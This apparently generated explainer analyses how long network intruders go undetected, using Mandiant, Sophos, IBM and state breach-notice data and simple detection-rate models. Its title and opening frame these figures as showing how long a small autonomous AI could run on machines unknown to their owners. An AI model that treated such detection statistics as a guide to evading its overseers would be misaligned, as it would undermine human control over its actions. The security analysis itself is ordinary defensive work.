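# How long network intruders stay undetected: dwell times since 2011 and what they imply for a small autonomous AI

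## What dwell time measures

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's first access to a computer network and the first detection of the intrusion by anyone who reports it. The best-known figures, which go back to 2011, come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate suspected break-ins. These figures also bear on the newer question of how long a small AI system could run on a few machines without the permission or knowledge of the people responsible for those machines.

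Dwell time is the number of days an intruder goes undetected in a network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days across all the cases the firm investigated in 2025, so half of those intrusions were detected within about two weeks. The median was 122 days, or about four months, for espionage cases and also for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. These figures are consistent because the overall median doesn't show how much longer than 14 days the slower half of cases lasted.

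### One intrusion, several clocks

In this invented example, an intruder breaks into a company with 300 staff on 1 March by exploiting a flaw in its remote-access appliance, the device employees use to connect from home. Three hours later the intruder logs in to a file server with a stolen password. On 9 March the security software on that server raises an alert, which nobody reads. On 20 March the intruder copies out the customer database. On 12 April a bank finds the records for sale on a criminal forum and calls the company the same day. The company hires investigators, who close the intruder's last way in on 19 April. On 10 June the company writes to its customers.

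Dwell time in this case runs from 1 March to 12 April, or 42 days. The alert of 9 March does not end it, because no person knew of the intrusion until the bank did. Dwell time would still be 42 days if the intruder had taken nothing. The bank's call counts as detection even though the company's own staff had found nothing. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2023* (2023) also counts the days that an intruder spends inside the victim's systems until detection.

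Several other intervals get quoted alongside dwell time, or in place of it.

| Interval | Starts | Stops | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a second machine | First access | First login elsewhere in the network | 3 hours |
| Dwell time | First access | First detection | 42 days |
| Time to contain | First detection | Removal of the intruder | 7 days |
| Time to public notice | First detection | Letters to customers | 59 days |

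People use the term "dwell time" loosely. The security company SecurView, in its glossary entry *Breach Dwell Time*, measures it until containment, which would make it 49 days in the invented case. Many security teams track "mean time to detect", which Rapid7, another vendor, calculates by dividing the total detection time for several incidents by the number of incidents. This covers roughly the same period as dwell time but averages it differently, which makes a large difference.

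Public notices also make dwell time harder to measure, because they often give the period of access but not the day of discovery. The security vendor Zero Hunt (2026) compared Mandiant's 14-day median with a case at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, where someone had unauthorised access to a research database from 20 September 2023 to 3 February 2026. That is 867 days by the calendar (Zero Hunt counts 858). The centre disclosed it on 17 April, 73 days after the access ended. If staff noticed the intruder before they shut off the access, the dwell time was shorter than 867 days, but the two dates alone don't show whether they did.

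Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the time between one criminal group's break-in and a second group gaining access. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds among the 9% of investigations that involved such a hand-off. In one of those investigations, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. These figures measure how fast attackers work, and an intrusion with a 22-second hand-off can still go unnoticed for months.

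Jurgen Kutscher (2024), who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, reports in *M-Trends 2024* that the company's red teams, which attack clients' networks by agreement to test them, need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. He gives a median dwell time of 10 days for 2023, so a competent attacker in a typical case had time to finish.

### Dating the first day

The end of an intrusion's hidden period is usually easy to date, because somebody made a call or opened an alert. The beginning is harder, because investigators have to work backwards from whatever revealed the intruder to the earliest trace in the logs (the records machines keep of logins, web requests and programs run). How far back they can go depends on log retention, which is how long an organisation keeps those records before deleting or overwriting them.

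In an example from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022), an antivirus alert on a client's mail server led to the discovery of a coinminer, a program that uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. The first suspected cause was a mail-server flaw that had made news earlier that year. But the client had kept its web logs for more than ten times the 2020 median dwell time of 24 days, or at least eight months. In those logs, investigators found web requests in which attackers had hidden commands to exploit an older flaw. They used the requests to date one group's arrival to February 2020 and another's to June 2020. Both groups had links to states. A third group, which had exploited the same flaw, had installed the coinminer.

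The June intruder had deleted files, and the team could not trace its movements with the ordinary Windows security logs. They traced it instead with a lesser-known Windows database that holds up to three years of user logins. They also rebuilt three of the deleted files from the commands that had created them.

Mandiant describes 90 days of logs as standard, and puts the average dwell time in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy back door, at 393 days. In a case of that length, a victim with 90 days of logs loses the records of the break-in about ten months before anyone looks for them. Scott Runnels, a technical director at Mandiant, said in SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* that "some of the more critical data falls out of the records." The same article defines dwell time as starting at the "assumed" initial intrusion, which is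 a fair description because the start date can be wrong.

### How victims find out

A victim can learn of an intrusion in three ways. In internal detection, its own staff or tools find the intrusion. In external notification, an outsider such as the police, a business partner or a security firm tells the victim. In adversary notification, the attacker tells the victim, normally with a ransom note. By Mandiant's count, the shares in 2025 were 52% internal, 34% external and 14% adversary.

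Dwell time depends heavily on how the intrusion comes to light. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a median for 2024 of 10 days when organisations found the intrusion themselves, 26 days when an outsider told them and 5 days when the attacker did. The 5-day figure doesn't reflect the defenders' skill, because the attackers revealed themselves once they had finished and were ready to demand payment.

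Mandiant used to count ransom notes as external notification, so its older figures are not directly comparable with newer ones. For 2022, it attributed 63% of detections to external notification, including the 8% of all intrusions it investigated that year that ransom notes had revealed. The comparable figure for 2025, which combines notifications from outsiders and attackers, is 48%.

Internal detection today relies heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on computers and servers that records activity and flags anything suspicious. EDR can be slow to detect an intruder, and its alerts can go unread. Both happened at a US federal agency where CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, was called in after EDR alerts pointed to an intruder. According to CISA's advisory, as quoted by the security vendor Anvilogic, the intruders got in through a flaw in a public-facing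 mapping server on 11 July 2024. The EDR software detected one of their tools on 15 July, but nobody at the agency saw the alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that the intruders broke into a second server on 24 July. The intrusion went unnoticed for three weeks, but the dwell time would have been four days if someone had read the first alert.

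So someone has to read an EDR alert. EDR also monitors only the machines that run it, and the agency's web server did not. Edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and remote-access appliances at the border of a network, generally cannot run EDR at all. They also have little storage, so they keep few traces for an investigator to find later. The intruder in the invented case came in through an edge device and could have stayed on it without ever touching the file server where the alert went off.

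### Median and mean

Suppose an incident-response firm investigates five intrusions in a year, with dwell times of 2, 5, 10, 60 and 900 days. The median is the middle value, 10 days. The mean is the total divided by five, about 195 days. Four of the five intrusions are shorter than the mean, and the fifth is more than four times as long.

If the longest case had lasted 90 days instead of 900, the median would still be 10, but the mean would drop to 33. The median depends on how many cases fall on either side of it, not on how long the longest ones last. That makes it a sensible summary of the ordinary intrusion, since one extreme case can't move it much, but a poor guide to how long a well-hidden intruder can last. The 14-day and 122-day figures are compatible for the same reason. Espionage cases are a minority and mostly sit in the upper half of the list, where their exact length doesn't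 affect the median.

### The chance of detection per day

A detection rate, the chance per day that someone notices an intrusion that is still hidden, is often more useful than a median dwell time. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant. If the rate is *r*, the share of intrusions still hidden after *t* days is then e^(−*rt*). Half remain hidden when *rt* equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the median dwell time is 0.693 divided by *r*. A median of 14 days corresponds to a rate of about 5% per day, and a median of 122 days to about 0.6%.

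| Median dwell time | Detection rate per day | Still hidden after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 23% | 1.2% | 1 in 70 million |
| 122 days | 0.6% | 84% | 60% | 13% |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the rate. It can also be used to test the assumption of a single constant rate, and the assumption fails. In 2021 the median dwell time across all of Mandiant's cases was 21 days. At a constant rate, about one intrusion in 170,000 would have lasted more than a year, but Mandiant found that 8% did.

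A constant detection rate does not fit the data even when ransomware cases, which tend to be short, are excluded. FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2021* (2021), published while the security company FireEye owned Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 45 days for the non-ransomware cases of 2020. At a constant rate, about 2 in 100,000 of those cases would have lasted 700 days or more, but 11% did.

A mixture of rates fits much better. Suppose half of all intrusions are easy to spot, with a 10% chance of discovery each day, and the other half are hard, with a 0.5% chance. The overall median is then about 22 days, 55% are discovered within 30 days, and 8% last more than a year. Mandiant's figures for 2021 were 21 days, 55% and 8%. The two rates were chosen to fit, so the match proves little, and it is poor for the longest intrusions. The mixture puts 1.5% of cases beyond 700 days, while Mandiant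 found 4%. Real discovery rates presumably vary more widely than these two.

Even this crude version changes how to read a median. In the mixture, the average chance of discovery is a little over 5% on the first day but below 1% among intrusions that have survived 30 days. The average falls because most of the easy intrusions have already been found and about 95% of those left are of the hard kind, not because any single intrusion has become harder to find. An intruder who has gone unnoticed for two months in this mixture has an even chance of lasting another four and a half months, regardless of the median for all cases.

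## Median dwell times reported by incident-response firms, 2011 to 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the median dwell time in the firm's incident-response cases for every year since 2011. From 2015 it also separates intrusions that victims detected themselves from those they learned about from someone else, including the attackers.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Someone else told the victim (days) | Victim found it (days) | Share that victims found |
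|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 320 | 56 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 107 | 80 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 186 | 57.5 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 184 | 50.5 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 141 | 30 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 73 | 12 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 28 | 18 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 46% |
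| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 25 | 9 | 52% |

The median dwell time halved between 2011 and 2014 and halved again by 2016. It fell most steeply between 2018 and 2020, from 78 days to 24. Assuming that the chance of discovery is the same on each day of an intrusion, that daily chance rose roughly from about 0.2% in 2011 to 5% in 2025.

The median has also risen three times, by two days in 2017, one day in 2024 and three days in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) describes the 2024 rise as the first since the firm began publishing these reports in 2010, but the median also rose in 2017, from 99 to 101 days.

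### Whose intrusions Mandiant counts

All of these cases come from Mandiant's own clients. The 2024 figures cover investigations that year in which its consulting arm found what Mandiant calls targeted attack activity. Mandiant has used calendar years since 2022, but some earlier figures cover different periods. The "2020" figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, and the "2021" figure covers October 2020 to December 2021.

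Mandiant reports its caseload in hours (more than 500,000 in 2025) rather than cases, but the number of cases can be worked out from its percentages. Every share in the 2025 breakdown by industry fits a whole number of cases out of 412, such as 70 in high tech (17%), and the breakdown by dwell time fits the same total. The same arithmetic gives about 440 cases for 2024.

If the hours and the cases cover the same investigations, the average case took about 1,200 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work for one person. Organisations that pay for that much help probably have a serious intrusion and a large network. High tech had the most cases in 2025, followed by finance, business and professional services, and healthcare.

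A few hundred cases a year are enough to show that the median fell from 416 days to 14, but too few to give much weight to the three-day rise from 2024 to 2025. The share of intrusions detected within a week fell from 45.1% in 2024 to 41.5% in 2025. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Mandiant attributes the higher median to espionage and North Korean IT workers, which may well be right, but the rise alone is weak evidence of a new trend.

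### Who raised the alarm

In 2015 the median dwell time was 320 days when someone else told the victim about the intrusion and 56 days when the victim's own staff or tools found it. By 2025 these medians had fallen to 25 and 9 days, respectively.

The share of intrusions that victims found themselves has changed much less steadily than the median dwell time. It jumped from 6% in 2011 to 37% in 2012, which looks more like a change in the kind of client than an improvement in security. It then rose to a peak of 62% in 2017, fell back to 37% in 2022 and stood at 52% in 2025. A rise in this share can't account for most of the fall in the median, which went from 99 days in 2016 to 14 in 2025 while the share barely changed, from 53% to 52%.

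Mandiant reports that the median for all notifications from outside the victim's organisation rose from 11 days to 25 in 2025, but this figure needs careful interpretation because it combines two groups whose own medians changed little. The median stayed at 26 days when police, security firms or other third parties told the victim, and rose from five days to seven when the attackers did.

For 2025, the separate medians of 26 days for intrusions reported by third parties and 7 days for those announced by attackers are safer to use than the combined median of 25 days. For every 100 intrusions, third parties reported 34 and attackers 14, so a combined median of 25 days means that 24 of those 48 had come to light by day 25. Third parties would account for about 17 of the 24, since their own median was 26 days, leaving about seven for attackers. But attackers had already announced about seven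 by day 7. So either hardly any attackers made contact between day 7 and day 25, or an unusual number of third-party warnings arrived on day 25 itself. Both are possible but seem unlikely.

### Spies, false employees and ransomware

The type of intruder makes a larger difference. In 2025, the median was 9 days for ransomware and 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a split between criminals who want immediate impact and the spies and insiders who want to stay.

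The IT workers are unusual intruders because their victims give them access. In the cases Mandiant had investigated by the end of 2024, they mostly did the work their employers expected, although some stole data and threatened to publish it after being dismissed. Several of those in the 2025 cases went unnoticed for more than a year. Security software has very little to flag when someone logs in with a company account and does a normal job.

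Criminals can also move slowly. In the 2025 Asia-Pacific cases, Mandiant found groups that spent months studying a victim's systems before diverting a payment.

In ransomware cases, the median dwell time was longer when the victim found the intrusion than when the attacker announced it. The medians were 12 and 5 days in 2025, and 29 and 5 days in 2024. A likely reason is that fast attackers reveal themselves within days, so the intrusions left for staff to find are mostly the slow ones. The samples are also small. Ransomware made up 13% of the 2025 caseload, or about 54 cases, and victims found only about 22 of those themselves.

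Ransomware made up so little of the 2025 caseload that excluding it only lowers the share of intrusions discovered within a week from 41.5% to 40.5%. Ransomware attackers revealing themselves to demand payment therefore do not explain most of that year's short dwell times.

### Regional differences

Median dwell times used to differ much more between regions. In 2015, Mandiant's median was 520 days in Asia-Pacific and 146 days worldwide. In the two most recent years, the regional medians have been within about three weeks of each other.

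| Region | Cases in 2025 (worked out from percentages) | Median 2024 (days) | Median 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 292 | 10 | 12 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 67 | 27 | 20 |
| Japan and Asia-Pacific | 51 | 6 | 15 |

About seven in ten of the 2025 cases came from the Americas, so the worldwide median mostly reflects intrusions there. The other two regions have so few cases that a handful can shift their medians. In Asia-Pacific, the share of intrusions lasting more than a year fell from 11.6% in 2024 to 2.0% in 2025, a drop from five cases to one.

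Part of the gap between regions comes from the mix of crimes. In 2024 attackers announced 18% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in the Americas but 3% of those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Median dwell times for ransomware were almost the same in the two regions that year, at six and seven days. For all other intrusions the median was 12 days in the Americas and 36 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a difference that the mix of crimes doesn't explain.

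### The spread behind the median

The median is a poor guide to the longest intrusions, so the full distribution of dwell times is more useful for judging how long an intruder can last. Mandiant gives this distribution for 2018 onwards.

| Year | Median (days) | A week or less | Over six months | Over a year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 78 | 15.0% | 32.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
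| 2019 | 56 | 22.2% | 30.1% | 20.8% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 24 | 35.3% | 20.8% | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 21 | 37.4% | 18.8% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 16 | 42.0% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 43.3% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 11 | 45.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 14 | 41.5% | 11.6% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

Between 2018 and 2025, the median dwell time fell by 82%, but the share of intrusions lasting more than a year fell by only 68%. In 2025, 25 of 412 intrusions had lasted more than a year, including one that had gone on for at least five years. None of the 25 involved ransomware, so they made up 7% of the 358 cases without it.

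The two measures can also move in opposite directions from one year to the next, so the median alone can mislead readers about the longest intrusions. In 2019 and again in 2022, the median fell while the share of year-long intrusions rose. In 2025, the median rose by three days, but intrusions of more than six months became less common, and the increase was all in cases that lasted between a week and six months. Mandiant noted something similar in 2012, when the mean rose as the median fell.

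Even the full distribution leaves out any intrusion that nobody has found yet.

### Sophos and its smaller clients

*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security company Sophos, gives a median dwell time of three days across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's median for nearly the same period is 14 days.

About 69% of the Sophos cases came from clients of its managed detection and response (MDR) service, which monitors their systems continuously. The data included only the critical cases among those clients. The other 31% were incident-response investigations of the kind that Mandiant does. The median dwell time was two days for the MDR cases and five days for the incident-response cases, or six days excluding ransomware.

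The clients also differ. In the Sophos data, 84% of cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% from those with 250 or fewer. Manufacturing was the largest sector, with about a fifth of the cases. Ransomware was also more common. The percentages Sophos gives for individual ransomware brands fit a total of 217 ransomware cases, a third of the caseload.

| | Mandiant | Sophos |
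|---|---|---|
| Period | January to December 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Cases | About 412 | 661 |
| From continuously monitored clients | No separate figure | 69% |
| Ransomware cases | 13% | About 33% |
| Median, all cases | 14 days | 3 days |
| Median, incident response only | 14 days | 5 days |
| Median, ransomware | 9 days | 5 days or less (incident response) |
| Median, no ransomware | Between 8 and 30 days | 6 days (incident response) |

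Two entries in the table are deductions. Sophos gives no median for ransomware alone, but its median is five days for all incident-response cases and six for those without ransomware, so the median for ransomware cases must be five days or less. The median for Mandiant's cases without ransomware is between eight and 30 days.

The monitored clients could account for the whole of the nearly fivefold gap. If Mandiant's 412 cases made up 31% of a larger collection, and the other 69% were cases from monitored clients with a median of two days, then half of the monitored cases, or about 35% of the collection, would be over by the end of the second day. If the remaining monitored cases ended at a steady rate, the median for the whole collection would be roughly three days, which matches the Sophos median, even though none of Mandiant's cases had become shorter.

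The cases also differ in other ways, because Mandiant's median is still nearly three times as long as Sophos's when the monitored clients are left out. It is longer both for cases with ransomware and for cases without. Differences in the clients' size and business probably explain much of this gap. A machine-parts maker with 200 staff has fewer computers for an intruder to hide among than a bank does, and is less likely to interest a foreign intelligence service. But Sophos gives no separate figure for espionage, so there is no way to check how much of the gap comes from spying.

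A firm's median dwell time can also change because it starts selling a new service. Sophos recently began offering incident response by the hour, so customers can afford to have a single suspicious login investigated. Sophos suspects this is why attempts to misuse hijacked business email accounts appeared four times as often in its data as the year before. Its median for incident-response cases fell by 29% over the same year. Small, quickly noticed email cases may have contributed to that fall, and so may the cases added from Secureworks, a competitor Sophos bought in February 2025.

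In the same dataset, attackers who stole data typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began, and they were detected less than two hours later. The theft didn't necessarily trigger detection, since some attackers will have gone straight on to encrypt files. But the timing suggests that many of these intruders stayed hidden until they did what they had come for, and that how long they stayed depended partly on their own timetable.

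Both medians are valid, because each describes the intrusions that the firm's own clients hired it to handle. For a small company with round-the-clock monitoring, two or three days is the better starting estimate. For a large organisation that calls in investigators only once it suspects an intrusion, 14 days is closer, with about a one in seventeen chance that the intruder has been there for more than a year.

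## Detection times in breach notices, public databases and surveys

The steep fall in Mandiant's median does not appear in the main sources independent of any one security firm's clients. In California breach notices, the median time to identify a breach was higher in 2020 than in 2012. In IBM's yearly survey, the average rose until 2021 and has since fallen by about a seventh. However, these sources count many incidents that an investigator like Mandiant would not see, which weakens them as evidence against the fall.

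### Breach notices in California

California law requires organisations to notify the state's attorney general of any breach that affects more than 500 residents, and the attorney general publishes the notices. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) uses 2,123 of these notices, collected by hand and covering January 2012 to December 2020. It measures the time from each breach to its identification, which is close to dwell time, and the time from each breach to its notice.

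The median time to identify a breach was 20 days and the mean was 102. The longest case, at 3,140 days, was a breach at the insurer Dominion National that began in 2010 and affected 2.9 million patients.

| Year of notice | Median to identification (days) | Mean to identification | Median to notification | Mean to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 69 | 54.5 | 122 |
| 2013 | 2 | 64 | 69.5 | 122 |
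| 2014 | 5.5 | 85 | 60 | 166 |
| 2015 | 35 | 101 | 78 | 193 |
| 2016 | 16 | 100 | 81.5 | 183 |
| 2017 | 14 | 116 | 114.5 | 223 |
| 2018 | 36 | 115 | 124.5 | 196 |
| 2019 | 37.5 | 133 | 143.5 | 215 |
| 2020 | 21 | 93 | 146 | 199 |

Xu and Nguyen see no clear pattern in the identification times. Their median certainly did not fall as Mandiant's did, from 243 days in 2012 to 24 in 2020. The two medians were almost equal by 2020, but theirs had risen to that level.

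The median of zero days in 2012 suggests that many of these breaches were not hidden intrusions. Among breaches with known dates, organisations identified about 29% on the day they happened. The notices also cover incidents without an intruder. In one, UC San Diego Health left sensitive material about participants in an HIV study open to everyone working at a local nonprofit.

A change in the mix of incidents could therefore hide a fall in dwell time. Suppose 60 of every 100 notices in one year concern laptops whose owners miss them the same day, and the other 40 concern hacks with a median of 200 days. The overall median is zero days. If a later year has 20 laptops and 80 hacks, and the median for hacks has dropped to 30 days, the overall median rises to about 20 days. These numbers are invented, but the mix has moved in that direction over the long run. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data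 Breach Report 2025* (2025), lost or stolen devices caused 45% of breaches two decades ago, while malicious activity causes most of them today.

About 37% of the notices also lack a time to identification, mostly because the organisation gave the date of the breach but not the date it discovered it. About 11% lack even the date of the breach. An organisation that can't date a break-in may well have discovered it late, after the logs were gone, so the known times probably over-represent breaches that were found quickly.

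Xu and Nguyen filled the gaps with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together. They fitted it to the 910 notices from 2012 to 2018 that had both times, then simulated 5,000 values for each missing entry and filled the entry with their average. The resulting median time to identification for those years was 41 days, higher than any single year's median in the original data. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the average is far above the median in data this skewed, so filling gaps with averages pushes the median up.

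They then built a forecasting model in which each new detection time depends on recent ones and the spread of times can change. The model estimated a level that one in twenty notices should exceed, which averaged 457 days in 2019 and 324 days in 2020. Over those two years, 22 notices exceeded it, almost exactly the predicted number. Long cases were far more common among Mandiant's clients, where 14% of intrusions in 2020 lasted over a year. Firms like Mandiant presumably get more of the espionage cases, which often involve no personal records and so don't require notice to residents.

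### The delay from breach to report

The median time to notification in California nearly tripled between 2012 and 2020. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found that delays grew in other states too. They used notices to the attorneys general of eight states, grouped by the quarter of the breach and the quarter of the report. Their model also estimated how many breaches organisations had yet to report. Without that estimate, delays for recent breaches would look too short because the slow reports had not yet arrived.

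The four largest groups of notices came from California, Indiana, Maine and Montana. California's group covered breaches affecting at least 500 residents, and the other three covered breaches affecting fewer than 250.

In California the average delay rose from 3.1 quarters for breaches in early 2017 to 3.4 quarters for those in late 2021, about four weeks longer. In Indiana it rose from 2.2 quarters to 2.9 by mid-2021, about nine weeks longer. Maine's average also rose after 2017. Montana's fell slightly, but even there the share of reports arriving in the same quarter as the breach dropped from 35% in late 2017 to 12% in late 2021.

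This delay is longer than dwell time because it continues after someone discovers the breach, while the organisation investigates, works out whose records the intruder reached and prepares the notice. In the invented case of the company with 300 staff, that work took 59 of the 101 days between the break-in and the letters. Maine law gives organisations 30 days to tell residents, counted only from when they know of the breach and have identified its scope.

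Avanzi and colleagues could not separate the two parts of the delay because only Maine supplied discovery dates, and only for three years. In the California figures, the mean time to notification rose by 77 days between 2012 and 2020 and the mean time to identification rose by 25, so most of the increase seems to have come after discovery. That estimate is rough because the two means cover different sets of notices.

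Breaches at suppliers also complicate the trend, because one slow discovery can appear in the data many times. When the travel company Sabre disclosed a breach of its hotel booking system in 2017, its affected clients had to report it individually. Delays jumped in several states at once for breaches dating from the third quarter of 2016 and the first quarter of 2020. A large supplier breach would produce this pattern, but Avanzi and colleagues could not establish the cause.

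### The VERIS Community Database

The VERIS Community Database is a public collection of disclosed security incidents in a standard format. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched its 5,856 reports for discovery times. Of the 1,795 incidents that involved hacking or malware, 325 had some information about the time to discovery, and only 150 had an exact figure.

The mean for those 150 was 198 days. Defenders discovered 23% of the incidents within 20 days, 33% within 60 days and about 72% within 198 days. The longest took six years, and that one case accounts for about 13 days of the mean.

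Like Mandiant's figures, these don't fit a constant detection rate. If the chance of discovery were the same every day and the mean were 198 days, only about 10% of incidents would be discovered within 20 days. The actual share was more than twice that, as would be expected if some incidents were easy to detect and others hard.

The 198-day mean is probably too high for hacking and malware incidents in general, because Farhang and Grossklags had to drop entries that gave only a unit, such as "Hours". Their separate list of 34 incidents with known containment times includes 16 entries that gave only a unit, and 15 of those were in seconds, minutes or hours. If all 175 dropped entries had the same mix, about half of the 325 incidents were discovered within a day. Many of these may have been attacks that defaced a website or took it offline, which are hard to miss. The 34 incidents may not be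 typical, but dropping the unit-only entries clearly removed many fast cases.

Farhang and Grossklags consider the timing data too limited for robust conclusions. They pooled incidents from all years up to 2016, so their results can't show whether detection times fell over that period.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is more current, covering incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Its data come from police, forensic firms, law firms and insurers as well as Verizon's own investigators, so a discovery time from it would be a useful check on Mandiant's figures. But the headline findings in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) don't include one.

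### IBM's yearly survey

The IBM survey gives a "mean time to identify" for each year, based on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. It left out very small and very large breaches, so the breaches studied ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records.

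*2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a SecureWorld article about the survey, gives 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, across 602 organisations.

| Edition | Mean time to identify (days) | Mean time to contain (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 191 | 66 |
| 2018 | 197 | 69 |
| 2019 | 206 | 73 |
| 2020 | 207 | 73 |
| 2021 | 212 | 75 |
| 2022 | 207 | 70 |
| 2023 | 204 | 73 |
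| 2024 | 194 | 64 |
| 2025 | 181 | 60 |
| 2026 | 183 | 64 |

IBM's average rose by 11% between the 2017 and 2021 editions, while Mandiant's median fell from 101 days to 21. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the American law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that complex and AI-driven attacks explain the latest increase in the combined time to identify and contain a breach. Identification time alone rose by only two days, which could easily come from a change in which organisations took part. Ponemon recruits a different set each year and doesn't choose them at random, and IBM warns that margins of error can't be applied to the results.

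Part of the gap between IBM's months and Mandiant's days arises because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. Mandiant's breakdown of its 2025 cases allows a rough estimate of their mean. If cases of a week or less average 3 days, those between a week and six months 45 days, those between six months and a year 260 days, and longer ones 600 days, the mean is about 73 days. That is five times the median of 14 but well short of IBM's 183. Xu and Nguyen advise insurers against relying on such means, citing IBM's report as an example.

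IBM and Mandiant also count different kinds of incident. Every breach in IBM's sample put thousands of records at risk, whereas Mandiant includes intrusions that defenders stop before the intruder reaches any data. About half of the breaches in IBM's 2025 edition came from human error or IT failure rather than an attack, but these don't explain the long average. Organisations took an average of 162 days to identify insiders' errors and 167 days to identify system errors, compared with 192 days for phishing.

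The remaining difference may come from how the two firms get their dates. Mandiant's investigators work from logs, while Ponemon relies on interviews. Some of Ponemon's averages are hard to believe as dwell times. The average was 178 days for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working, so users normally notice them at once. It was more than 180 days when the attacker disclosed the breach, while Mandiant's median for such cases in 2024 was 5 days. Interviewees may be giving rough guesses, or including the time it took to understand a breach as well as to notice it. IBM's trend could still be informative if these errors stay much the same from year to year, but the figures themselves are poor estimates of how long intruders stay hidden.

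IBM and Mandiant agree more closely on who finds breaches. Organisations' own teams and tools found 50% of the breaches in IBM's 2025 report and 43% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024.

In the 2025 survey, the mean time to identify breaches involving shadow AI (AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval) was 185 days, only four days more than for all breaches. This is the time taken to notice the breach. The unapproved tool may have been running for much longer, or may never have been hidden.

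California's time to identification is the closest of these measures to dwell time, but the data end in 2020 and mix hacks with errors. The fall in Mandiant's median is therefore best treated as a finding about the intrusions that such firms investigate. The fall may be more widespread, but the independent sources don't confirm that.

| Source | What is timed | Who is counted | Direction of the trend |
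|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Nguyen | Breach to identification | Organisations notifying California's attorney general, 2012–2020 | No clear pattern |
| Xu and Nguyen | Breach to notification | The same organisations | Median up from 54.5 to 146 days |
| Avanzi and colleagues | Breach to report | Organisations notifying eight states, 2012–2021 | Longer after 2017 in California, Indiana and Maine, slightly shorter in Montana |
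| Farhang and Grossklags | Breach to discovery | Victims in 150 disclosed hacking or malware incidents, up to 2016 | No trend given |
| IBM | Breach to identification, from interviews | About 600 organisations in each recent edition | Up until 2021, down until 2025, then up by two days |

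## Why the median fell

The median dwell time could have fallen because defenders notice intruders sooner, because attackers finish sooner, or because more cases involve attackers who reveal themselves. The main example of the last is ransomware, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Ransomware made up 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2019 and 13% in 2025, while the median fell from 56 days to 14. A growing share of ransomware therefore can't explain the net fall over those years, although it does explain some of the movement in between. Faster detection is the most likely cause of much of the rest, but it seems to have done little to shorten the intrusions that are hardest to find.

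### How the mix of cases moves a median

Suppose there are only two kinds of intrusion. Fast ones have a median dwell time of 5 days, which is typical of ransomware, and slow ones have a median of 122 days, as espionage cases did in 2025. If each kind has a constant detection rate, the rates are about 13.9% and 0.57% per day. When a share *f* of the cases is fast, the share of all cases still hidden after *t* days is

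*f* e^(−0.139*t*) + (1 − *f*) e^(−0.0057*t*)

The median is the value of *t* at which this equals one half.

| Share of fast cases | Overall median (days) | Hidden for over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83 | 10.1% |
| 40% | 33 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 17 | 6.3% |
| 60% | 11 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 7 | 2.5% |

Raising the share of fast cases from 20% to 80% cuts the median from 83 days to 7, even though neither kind of intrusion has become shorter. The median drops because the middle case is now a fast one instead of a slow one. The share of intrusions lasting more than a year falls much less, by a factor of four, in proportion to the share of slow cases.

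### Ransomware's share of the cases

The real mix has changed less than in this example. Since 2019, ransomware has made up between 13% and 25% of Mandiant's cases.

| Year | Ransomware share | Median, ransomware (days) | Median, all other cases (days) | Median, all cases (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | – | 56 or more | 56 |
| 2020 | 25% | 5 | 45 | 24 |
| 2021 | 23% | 5 | 36 | 21 |
| 2022 | 18% | 9 | 16 to 35 | 16 |
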